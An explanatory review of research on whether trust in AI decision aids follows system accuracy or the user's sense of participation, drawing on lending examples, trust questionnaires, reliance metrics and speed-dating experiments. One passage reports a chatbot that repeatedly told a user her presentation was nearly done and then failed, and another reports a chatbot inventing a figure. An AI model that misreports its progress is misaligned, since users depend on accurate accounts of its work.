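# Does trust in AI-assisted decisions depend on the system's accuracy or on the decision-maker's sense of taking part?

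## What would it mean for trust to follow accuracy, or to follow participation?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Banks, hospitals and employers use such systems, and researchers have long asked what makes the person trust the recommendation. Some hold that people trust a system because it is usually right, and others that people trust it when the decision still feels like their own or the process seems fair.

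*AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a framework for matching human supervision to risk, gives an example from bank lending. A model uses an applicant's income, credit history and reason for borrowing to estimate the chance of default, then recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer accepts the recommendation or overrides it, perhaps because the applicant recently changed jobs or went through a period of hardship. The officer is the decision-maker, and the applicant, who has to live with the result, is the decision subject.

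If 85 of every 100 recommendations are correct, the system's actual accuracy is 85%. The officer has probably never seen that figure and judges from experience, which is one-sided in lending because the officer finds out when a borrower defaults but not when a rejected applicant would have repaid. The officer's own estimate, say 70%, is the perceived accuracy. Reliance is whether the officer follows, adjusts or rejects a recommendation. Following a wrong recommendation is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Appropriate reliance is following the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones.

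### Trust is an attitude, reliance is something people do

Much of the research on decision aids starts from a definition of trust by Lee and See (2004). *Trust in automation* defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. A loan officer using a decision aid, for example, wants borrowers who repay and will have to answer for those who don't.

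The main alternative comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". They had colleagues and managers in mind, and AI researchers later borrowed the definition. The last clause matters because control can produce cooperation without trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that an employee may cooperate with someone they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. The employee runs little risk, so the cooperation is no evidence of trust. Similarly, a loan officer who is free to override a model can consult it while thinking poorly of it, since a bad recommendation does no damage until somebody accepts it.

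*Trust Us*, a paper that combines the two definitions, treats trust as an attitude that people weigh against perceived risk before they form an intention to rely on a system. If that is right, being able to override a system could make people more willing to use it by lowering the perceived risk, without changing how much they trust it.

According to Lee and See, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to reliance if circumstances allow. Often they don't allow it. An officer may trust the model but have no time to open it, or may trust their own judgement more. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review current psychological research and find mismatches between trust and reliance in both directions. Some people report trusting an AI system but don't use it. In one cross-cultural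 study, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves trust. Everett and colleagues argue that developers can make a model safe and reliable but cannot program trust, because people form that impression for themselves, sometimes from limited cues. Lee and See use the word "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capabilities. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted its navigation system too much and failed to step in when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

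Some philosophers argue that a person can rely on a machine, as on a chair, but cannot trust it, because it has no goodwill and makes no commitments. Everett and colleagues allow that this may be correct but reply that people still treat AI as something to trust. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon".

### Control, participation and the sense of agency

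Talk of people "wanting control" over algorithms tends to run together three things that can come apart.

Real control is power over what happens. The loan officer has outcome control if they can change or refuse the result. They have process control if they can influence how the model produces its recommendation, for instance by having it give less weight to a recent job change. Participation is the part of the work left to the decision-maker: adjusting a number, correcting an error, approving a result, or giving a first answer before the recommendation appears. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its result.

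An officer who clicks "approve" on two hundred recommendations a day has full outcome control but may feel hardly any agency. Another officer who types careful comments that nobody reads is participating and may well feel influential, but has no process control. So a finding that "control raises trust" could mean that people respond to actual control, to participating, or to the feeling of agency, and each reading would lead to a different design for the bank's software.

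### Good algorithms that people reject, and sometimes prefer

The question goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on how statistical formulas predicted better than human experts. The experts did not believe it. Decision researchers often retold the story, but according to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), decades passed before anyone tested this mistrust in experiments. Companies were also reluctant. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, even though the firms that did made fewer errors.

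*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice where one would accept equal or worse advice from a human. In its experiments, people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it perform, even when they had watched it beat a human forecaster. They also lost more confidence in the algorithm than in the human when both made the same mistake. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that trust simply tracks accuracy, since the participants had seen evidence of the algorithm's accuracy.

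That work doesn't show that people dislike algorithms in general, though later writers often cited it as proof that they do. Logg and colleagues note that people in its control groups chose the algorithm's forecast more often than their own or another person's. Their own experiments found the opposite of aversion, which they called algorithm appreciation. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and then received a piece of advice, 163 pounds, which was almost exactly right. Logg and colleagues told some of them that the number came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for the rest. When Logg and colleagues asked active researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, the researchers predicted aversion.

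The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who made forecasts for a living. Both conditions apply to the loan officer. The professionals took less algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. This could reflect a wish to keep the decision for oneself, but Logg and colleagues suggest that people may simply overrate their own judgement, whoever the adviser is.

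Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 participants in a meta-analysis and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which depended heavily on context and was changing over time. Another meta-analysis, by Xin Qin and colleagues, covered more than 160 studies and over 80,000 people. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, it found that people preferred AI only when they thought both that it was more capable than humans and that the task needed no personal treatment, so capability seems to be necessary but not sufficient.

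### Three accounts of where trust comes from

On the accuracy account, people trust a system to the extent that they believe it gets things right. Lee and See list performance (what a system does and how reliably) as one of three bases of trust, along with process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which features of the system, such as reliability, predicted trust better than features of the person or the surroundings. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) argues that people fall back on how consistently a machine performs because it has no motives to judge. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) found that patients preferred the AI when they knew it performed better. They had re-examined the data of Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge,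 who had claimed that patients always prefer a human provider, and found that this held only when the two had equal track records.

Trust can follow accuracy only as people perceive it, because they can't respond to an error rate they haven't noticed. In a lending experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants could partly tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. They followed the correct ones more often, even without any explanation of the model's reasoning. But participants who were given explanations based on the features behind each prediction still followed 62.5% of the wrong recommendations.

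According to the agency account, trust comes from the decision-maker's own role in the decision. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* is the usual starting point for this account. It found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even a little. One reason may be that people think better of a result they helped produce, and another that they come to understand a system by working on it. They may also worry less about errors they expect to catch, but this explanation hardly competes with the accuracy account, because a loan officer who expects to catch the model's mistakes is expecting more accurate loan decisions.

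The newest statement of the agency view concerns chatbots. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues interviewed and observed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of them daily users. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had made her far more capable over time. Beacock and colleagues conclude that such perceived gains often affect whether people keep using AI more than errors do.

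This evidence is at best suggestive about the loan officer. Beacock and colleagues use "agency" to mean a broad sensation of being able to shape one's life, which they distinguish from the narrower sense of agency over a particular action. They recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so the sample probably left out people who had quit because of errors, and they acknowledge that interviews cannot establish causes. Their participants also didn't necessarily trust the chatbots. A medical student whose chatbot had invented a key figure in some investment advice told them, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." If this attitude is typical, the feeling of agency explains why people keep using a system even though they don't trust it.

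On the fairness account, trust also depends on a moral judgement. Mayer and colleagues held that trust rests on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. They counted fairness under integrity, the perception that the other party keeps to acceptable principles. Everett and colleagues similarly divide trust in AI into performance trust (that it works) and moral trust (that it is ethical and sincere). They note that people strongly distrust autonomous weapons, even though these could be more efficient than human soldiers, largely because the weapons seem less moral. A loan officer might likewise accept that a model predicts defaults well but distrust it because it turns down women more often than men with the same finances. Fairness is also linked to participation, because theories of procedural justice treat having a say as part of what makes a procedure fair.

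The same account need not apply to every system. Everett and colleagues report a study of 20 AI systems in which both performance and morality were associated with trust, but performance was the stronger indicator for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. The accounts differ on whether trust changes with accuracy or with participation when the other is held constant.

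| Account | Accuracy changes, participation stays fixed | Participation changes, accuracy stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Trust moves with accuracy, once the decision-maker notices the change | Trust stays where it was |
| Agency | Trust hardly moves while the decision still feels like the person's own | Trust rises if the added participation feels like influence |
| Fairness | Trust moves if the errors seem unfair, for instance because they fall on one group | Trust rises if having a say makes the procedure seem fairer |

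The accuracy row leaves out the possibility that participation changes how accurate the system seems, even if its recommendations stay the same. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that giving a system feedback affects both. A change in trust after a change in participation therefore supports the agency account only if perceived accuracy did not also change.

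### Why a survey cannot settle the matter

If a bank surveyed its loan officers and found that those who felt most in control also trusted the model most, the result would fit the agency account, but several other things could also produce it.

Part of the correlation between felt control and trust may come from the questionnaire. Everett and colleagues list the scales that researchers use to measure trust in AI, and one 16-item scale includes the statement that the user feels in control when operating the system. A trust score from that scale therefore already includes felt control. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a study of decision aids, avoids this problem by scoring one question about control separately from eight about trust. But one of those eight is about whether the aid is "very reliable", so its trust score still overlaps with perceived accuracy.

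Trust may also affect the perceptions that are assumed to cause it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people worked with a model biased against women. Those who generally trusted AI noticed direct bias as well as anyone else, but they were less likely to think the model unfair when the bias worked through a proxy, a feature that stands in for gender. A survey of those people would show trust and perceived fairness going together, and a reader might conclude that people trusted AI because it seemed fair. Similarly, an officer who already trusts the bank's model may feel in control because its recommendations seldom seem worrying.

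An accurate system could also increase both officers' sense of agency and their trust. If one branch of the bank has such a system, its officers rarely need to dispute the recommendations, so they feel in charge of their work and trust the system. The survey would then show a strong link between agency and trust, even though accuracy caused both. To separate the effects of accuracy and agency, an experimenter has to assign officers at random, vary the accuracy of the recommendations while holding the officers' powers constant, vary their powers while holding the recommendations constant, and record perceived accuracy, trust and reliance each time.

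## How are trust and the sense of agency measured?

An experiment like that needs separate measures of trust, perceived accuracy, reliance and the sense of agency. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people, and reliance by counting what people do with the advice. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with a questionnaire. Several popular questionnaires include statements about how well the system works, which matters a good deal for the dispute between the accuracy and agency accounts.

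### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000, for automated systems in general. People rate how far they agree with twelve statements. Seven express trust, such as "the system is dependable", and five express distrust. The statements cover topics such as deceit, reliability and integrity, according to *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022).

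Jian and colleagues thought of trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, because people who scored high on one tended to score low on the other. Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust answers and average all twelve. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and then rated the systems. A single dimension fitted the answers poorly, and the fit became acceptable only when trust and distrust were scored separately. With averaging, a loan officer who finds the bank's model dependable but is still wary of it could get the same middling score as an officer who has no opinion either way.

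Researchers also tend to reword the statements, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications make changes like this to a validated questionnaire. Few of the researchers who make such changes check that the new version still works.

Madsen and Gregor published another questionnaire in 2000, on trust between people and computers. Its five parts cover perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith and personal attachment. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) lists one of its statements, "The system performs reliably", in a survey of trust scales. Körber's 2019 questionnaire on trust in automation has one part on reliability and competence and a separate, very short part on trust itself, with statements such as "I trust the system".

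Someone who rates the statement "The system performs reliably" is estimating the system's accuracy. Suppose a bank's loan officers rate their trust in an AI model on a scale of ten statements, each scored from 1 to 5, and three of the statements are about reliability. The bank then improves the model's accuracy from 70% to 90%. The officers notice, and they rate those three statements one point higher and the other seven the same. Their average trust score rises by 0.3. An experimenter would report that accuracy raised trust, though the officers had only noticed the improvement. Such a scale favors the view that trust depends on accuracy. Scales that ask about feeling in control similarly favor the view that it depends on a sense of agency.

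If believing that a system is reliable already counts as trusting it, then "trust follows perceived accuracy" is partly true by definition, and no experiment could fully refute it. One could still defend the reliability statements, because trust in Lee and See's sense involves expecting help from a system, and it is hard to expect help from one that seems unreliable. But it is cleaner to ask for perceived accuracy as a number ("Out of 100 recommendations, how many do you think are right?") and to measure trust with statements that don't mention performance.

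### Counting what people do with the advice

Experiments on reliance come in two designs. In a one-step design, the decision-maker sees the case and the recommendation together and decides once. In a two-step design, they give their own answer, then see the recommendation, and can then change their mind. The most common measures are simple proportions, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of people who overestimate their own competence, defines as follows:

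Agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

Switch rate = decisions that the person switched to match the advice ÷ decisions where their first answer differed from it

Suppose two loan officers, Ana and Ben, each judge 20 applications before seeing what the model recommends. Ana's first answers match the model's in 12 cases, and she switches to its answer in 2 of the other 8. Ben's match in only 6 cases, and he switches in 8 of the other 14. Both end up agreeing with the model on 14 of the 20 applications, an agreement rate of 70%, but Ana's switch rate is 25% and Ben's is 57%. Only Ben's behaviour looks much like trust, because he often changes his answer to match the model's, while Ana reaches most of the same answers on her own.

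Researchers use two steps mainly because, with only one, they can't distinguish Ana from Ben without knowing what each would have answered alone. But making people commit to an answer first may change how they treat the advice, which is what the study is trying to measure.

When the answer is a quantity, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their own estimate towards the advice:

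Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. If an officer first values a house at £100,000, the model estimates £140,000 and the officer settles on £120,000, the weight of advice is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1. The figures of 45% and 30% in Logg and colleagues' experiment with photographs are weights of advice. The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. It also doesn't show whether the final estimate is more accurate than the first. In this example, the officer's revision halves the error if the house is worth £140,000 but triples it, from £5,000 to £15,000, if the house is worth £105,000.

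Written advice needs a different measure, because a person can use some sentences of a chatbot's answer and drop others. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people wrote plans and could ask an AI for a suggestion. The researchers scored the similarity between the final plan and the suggestion from 0 to 1. When people asked for advice, 53% of their plans scored above 0.8, compared with 5% when they declined it. The 5% gives some idea of how often plans are this similar just because good plans resemble each other. People relied on the advice more when they were confident in the AI and less when they were confident in themselves. Reliance on a chatbot therefore partly reflects how people view their own ability, which a trust questionnaire wouldn't measure.

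### When is reliance appropriate?

None of these measures depends on whether the advice was correct. An officer who follows every recommendation has a perfect agreement rate, even if the model is wrong on some applications.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of rates in 2023 to deal with this. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions case by case. In words, they are:

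Relative AI reliance = cases where the person started wrong, got right advice and ended right ÷ all cases where they started wrong and got right advice

Relative self-reliance = cases where the person started right, got wrong advice and ended right ÷ all cases where they started right and got wrong advice

Suppose the officer starts out wrong and the model is right on 10 applications, and the officer switches to the model's answer on 6 of them. Relative AI reliance is then 60%. On 5 others, the officer starts out right and the model is wrong, and the officer keeps the original answer on 2, so relative self-reliance is 40%.

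Both rates are needed to see whether someone can tell good advice from bad. An officer who always follows the AI's advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and one who never does scores the reverse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was higher with explanations that included examples of similar cases than with explanations based on features (by between 0.3% and 32.9%, at 99% confidence). However, relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation (by between 1.0% and 24.6%, at 95% confidence). The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow advice, whether good or bad, which would look like an improvement if only relative AI reliance were reported.

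A practical weakness of the two rates is that they use few of the cases, because they leave out every case where the person and the system are both right or both wrong at the start. In an experiment with 15 cases where the system is wrong on 4, if people answer about two-thirds of those 4 correctly on their own, each person's relative self-reliance is calculated from two or three decisions.

Researchers have not agreed on what appropriate reliance is, either. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, started from 729 search results and kept 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. They sorted these by three views. Ten experiments took what they call the traditional view, which only asks whether people ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, the appropriateness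 view. Two used the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, in which the question is whether the technology's influence on the person helped or harmed the decision. The same behaviour can get quite different names:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
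| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

When an officer starts out wrong and accepts good advice, this counts as appropriate reliance under one view and beneficial over-reliance under another. When the officer and the model make the same mistake, it counts as over-reliance under the traditional view, even though the officer would have made the mistake without the model. This case is not covered by the appropriateness view.

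The choice of measures was just as scattered. The most common one was plain decision accuracy, in 16 of the 22 experiments, and it says nothing about how people used the advice. Thirteen reported over-reliance, 8 under-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. Agreement and switch rates each appeared in 8. Even a shared name doesn't guarantee a shared measure. In the review's appendix, over-reliance is the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. Other researchers simply take the share of wrong recommendations that people accepted, which also includes people who were wrong to begin with. (The appendix also prints the weight of advice upside down, so that the house example would give 2 instead of 0.5.)

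This makes it hard to compare experiments. If one team reports that explanations increased over-reliance and another that they didn't, the teams may have counted different things. It is also unclear how far these results apply to a bank, since 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers and 7 used a simulated AI system. Nearly all the measures assume that each case has a right answer, but Raees and Papangelis point out that text from generative AI often has no fixed right answer.

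### Do people who report more trust rely more?

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bremen tested whether a trust questionnaire and a count of behaviour measure the same thing, in which case researchers could use either. Participants imagined working in a student support office, where students at risk of dropping out could get extra support. They saw the records of 15 second-year university students, with grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debt, and judged whether each student would graduate or drop out. An AI system gave a prediction for each student, but the participants made the final decision.

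Spillner and colleagues simulated the AI system and fixed its predictions in advance so that 4 of the 15 were wrong, an accuracy of 73%. They did this because a model trained on the real data would have been right more than 95% of the time, which would have made following it the obvious strategy. Half of the participants decided in one step and half in two. Some in each half also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three features that best fitted the prediction. Nobody learned during the task whether a decision had been correct.

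Of the 300 people recruited, 298 finished. Afterwards they filled in a shortened version of Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, without the parts on understandability and personal attachment. The remaining parts covered reliability, technical competence and faith, and the first two are about how well the system works. Average trust was 3.22 out of 5. People agreed with the AI on 73% of cases, and those in the two-step group switched in 35% of the cases where their first answer differed from the AI's. That group's accuracy was 67% before the advice. Final accuracy in the experiment was 73%, no better than the AI alone.

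The correlation between reported trust and the agreement rate was r = .25, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. The correlation with the switch rate was also .25, though only the 146 people in the two-step group could switch. Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences between people on one measure that goes along with differences on the other. Differences in reported trust therefore accounted for about 6% of the differences in agreement.

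The standard deviation (typical spread) of agreement rates was 12.5 percentage points. With a correlation of .25, a person whose trust is one standard deviation above average would agree with the AI about 3 percentage points more often than average, which is about half a decision over 15 students.

Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are related but distinct, and should be measured separately. They are probably right, but the correlation of .25 between the two is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because 15 decisions give only a rough measure of how much a person relies on advice. If everyone had the same 73% chance of agreeing with the AI on each case, luck alone would spread their agreement rates by about 11 percentage points, and the observed spread was only slightly larger. Luck would account for somewhat less if some cases were easier than others. Still, such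 noise pulls correlations towards zero, so the true link between trust and reliance could be a good deal stronger than .25. In the same experiment, people who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it as much as everyone else, which is better evidence that the two are distinct.

Agreement and switching correlated at .70. Some of this is arithmetic, since every switch towards the AI also counts as an agreement.

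In the Bremen study, people who had to decide before seeing the AI's advice accepted more of the wrong advice than the one-step group, with odds about 1.6 times as high. This was surprising because many researchers recommend the two-step design on the grounds that people who have already thought about a case should be less likely to accept a bad recommendation, and Buçinca and colleagues found that in 2021. Spillner and colleagues suggest that spending time on a first answer made people more open to the AI's suggestion. They also note that the stakes were imaginary, so the result may not hold when mistakes have real consequences. Reported trust showed no such overall difference between the designs, so a researcher who used only the questionnaire would have missed the increase in over-reliance. With explanations, trust was higher in the two-step group (3.34 against 3.09), and without them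 it was slightly lower (3.20 against 3.25).

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents. For each claim, participants chose either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research. The correlation between trust and using the prediction was .425, so the two shared 18% of their variance, about three times as much as in Bremen.

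The questionnaire probably explains part of the gap. Several of its ten statements were about intentions, such as "I would not hesitate to use the information the AI system supplied to me". People filled it in after deciding eight times whether to use that information, so their answers were likely to match their behaviour to some degree. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the experiment with the same questionnaire and correlation, but changes the name of the score from trust to "subjective reliance", which seems more accurate. The available choices also differed. A Bremen participant who doubted the AI had to commit to the opposite answer, whereas a doubtful fact-checker could ask for more research.

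The printed results are also inconsistent. Warren and colleagues report an overall correlation of .425 between trust and agreement, but negative correlations in all three explanation groups (−.35, −.17 and −.35). The groups had similar average trust and similar average agreement, so combining them could not produce a clearly positive correlation. The three negative figures most likely belong to a different analysis, of how often people used the evidence, where the overall correlation was −.29. The thesis repeats them unchanged. This inconsistency is a reason for some caution about the .425 until it is corrected.

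Even taken at face value, it leaves 82% of the differences in reliance unexplained. Some of the rest has little to do with the system's qualities. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who distrusted AI answers but used them heavily, because they could ask a chatbot at 2 a.m. without being judged. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that a consistently unhelpful assistant still persuaded people 48% of the time when they got no feedback on whether their answers were correct.

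Researchers use "trust" to mean both what people report feeling and what they do. When Jones and colleagues write that people trusted an assistant a certain percentage of the time, they mean that the assistant persuaded people that often. A reader who wants to know whether accuracy or participation raises trust has to check which of the two each study measured. They are only modestly correlated, so an intervention could easily change one without changing the other.

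These correlations also can't show what would happen to one loan officer's reliance if that officer's trust went up. Since the questionnaires came after the decisions, relying on the system could have shaped the answers.

### Ratings of agency and intentional binding

The obvious way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people, after a decision, to rate a statement such as "I felt in control of the outcome" or "The decision was mine". This is easy to do, and the statement can refer to the decision itself, which is what the agency account is about.

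When people rate their sense of agency, they may reason about the answer instead of reporting a feeling, because they rarely wonder whether they caused their own actions and the question can seem strange. A loan officer who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day may answer "yes, I decided" only because they know their name is on the file. The wording is also ambiguous, since "in control" could refer to real control, to participation or to the feeling of agency.

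Psychologists have looked for ways to measure the sense of agency without asking people about it. The best known measure is intentional binding, which Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras introduced in 2002. A participant watches a clock hand go round and presses a key whenever they like. A tone follows 250 milliseconds later. In some blocks, the participant reports where the hand was when they pressed the key, and in others, where it was when they heard the tone. In comparison trials, they press the key and no tone follows, or they hear a tone without pressing the key.

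When their own key press causes the tone, people perceive the press as slightly later and the tone as slightly earlier than in the comparison trials, so the gap between them seems shorter. If someone feels the press 15 milliseconds late and hears the tone 45 milliseconds early, for example, a 250-millisecond gap feels like 190 milliseconds. The shortening disappears when a machine moves the participant's finger, so it seems to depend on acting voluntarily. Researchers take a larger shortening as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Since participants only report times, they are unlikely to adjust their answers to please the experimenter or to look responsible.

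Intentional binding works over fractions of a second and for simple actions, but a loan decision has its effects over months or years, and nobody can measure the felt gap between approving a loan and the borrower repaying it. An experimenter could measure the felt gap between clicking "approve" and hearing a confirmation sound, but that would show the sense of agency over the sound. A loan officer who approves everything without reading might well show normal binding, because the finger movement was voluntary, while feeling that the model made the decision. People can have a strong sense of agency over a movement and a weak one over the larger goal it serves, and most laboratory work has focused on the movement.

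Binding also occurs, more weakly, when people watch someone else act, so it isn't purely a measure of one's own agency either. Part of it seems to come from working out afterwards what caused what. When a tone follows the key press only some of the time, the felt time of the press shifts only on trials where the tone occurs. By then the press is over, so a prediction made beforehand can't explain the shift.

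Ratings and binding can disagree without either being wrong, because ratings are closer to a judgement about the decision and binding is closer to the experience of a movement. Neither shows how much control a person really has, so an experimenter has to examine the system to find that out. *Metrics for Explainable AI* suggests measuring controllability, the extent to which a person can produce the results they intend, and correctability, how easily they can bring the machine's output into line with the facts or their own judgement. In the bank, this would mean checking whether an officer's correction changes the recommendation, and recording that separately from whether the officer feels that it does.

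## Does trust rise and fall with the system's accuracy?

Trust mostly rises and falls with a system's accuracy, provided that people can see how accurate the system is. When experimenters change the accuracy without changing the decision-maker's role, people usually report more trust in the more accurate system and follow it more often. But actual accuracy has to change perceived accuracy, which then has to change trust. The first step fails quite often, and there are signs that the second can fail too.

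### Stated accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether telling people a model's accuracy affects their trust in it. The 1,994 participants each read about 40 speed dates. For each date, they guessed whether one person would want to see the other again, saw the model's prediction and could then change their guess. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions, but some participants read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, while others read nothing about its accuracy.

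Over the first 20 dates, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switch rates and 5% of the variation in reported trust. Each participant then saw their own score for those 20 dates and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. Over the last 20 dates, the stated accuracy accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switch rates and 0.8% in reported trust. A ten-cent bonus for each correct answer made no detectable difference in either half.

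A second experiment, with 757 people, varied the accuracy score shown on the screen. When the model had actually scored 100%, people who had read "90%" followed it more than people who had read "60%". When it had scored 55%, the two groups did not differ detectably. A difference reappeared in a third experiment that compared 90% with 50%, so the displayed score still had some effect.

Stating a model's accuracy changes people's estimates of it surprisingly little, even before they have any experience of the model. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and asked them, case by case, how likely the model's prediction was to be correct. Among people who saw the less accurate set of predictions, a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised this estimate by 2.7 percentage points. Each prediction also came with a confidence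 score, which may have distracted people from the stated accuracy.

Two studies of deception detection, in which people judge whether a text is deceptive, reached different results on whether stating the system's accuracy raises trust. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trusted the machine's predictions more when they saw any accuracy figure, even 50%. The effect nearly vanished when the experimenters also explained the 50% as a frequency, so perhaps some people had not understood how little it meant. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust. Yin and colleagues' results don't fully match either study: high figures raised trust, but low ones had about the same effect as no figure. A bank that prints "90% accurate" on its software can probably expect some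 extra trust at first, and much less of it once the officers have seen results.

### Observed accuracy

In their third experiment, Yin and colleagues recruited 1,042 people and set the model's accuracy on the first 20 dates at 55%, 80% or 100%. Everyone saw the same predictions for the last 20 dates. People who had seen the model do better switched to its answer more often and reported more trust, whether they had read that it was 50% or 90% accurate. This is strong evidence that trust depends on accuracy, because by the second half people differed only in what they knew about the model's record and were equally free to ignore its advice.

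Rechkemmer and Yin give the sizes of these effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among people. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Their figures for the second half of the task are:

| Measure | Observed accuracy, 95% against 55% | Stated accuracy, 90% against 60% | Model's confidence, high against low |
|---|---|---|---|
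| Perceived accuracy of the predictions | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Agreement rate | 0.35 | 0.15 | No clear effect |
| Switch rate | 0.75 | 0.19 | No clear effect |
| Reported trust | 0.77 | 0.10 (could be zero) | No clear effect |

The comparison slightly favors observed accuracy, which varied by 40 percentage points while stated accuracy varied by 30. That difference in range can't explain the gap between 0.77 and 0.10. High stated accuracy raised switching and reported trust only when the model had also done well in practice.

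These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the agency account. People answered first, saw the advice and had the final say throughout, yet their trust changed by three-quarters of a standard deviation. So accuracy matters even when people keep full control. The experiments can't show whether participation also matters, because everyone had the same amount of it.

Accuracy also seems to matter more than explanations. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), Papenmeier and colleagues tested classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, with explanations that varied in how closely they matched the classifier's real workings. They measured trust by how often people abandoned a correct answer to follow the classifier. Every version of the 97% classifier ranked at least as high as every version of the 76% one, and the 3% versions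 came last. But a classifier that is wrong 97% of the time is an extreme case, and most people would notice its errors. Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis also supports a link between accuracy and trust, since it found that features of the system were the best predictors of trust.

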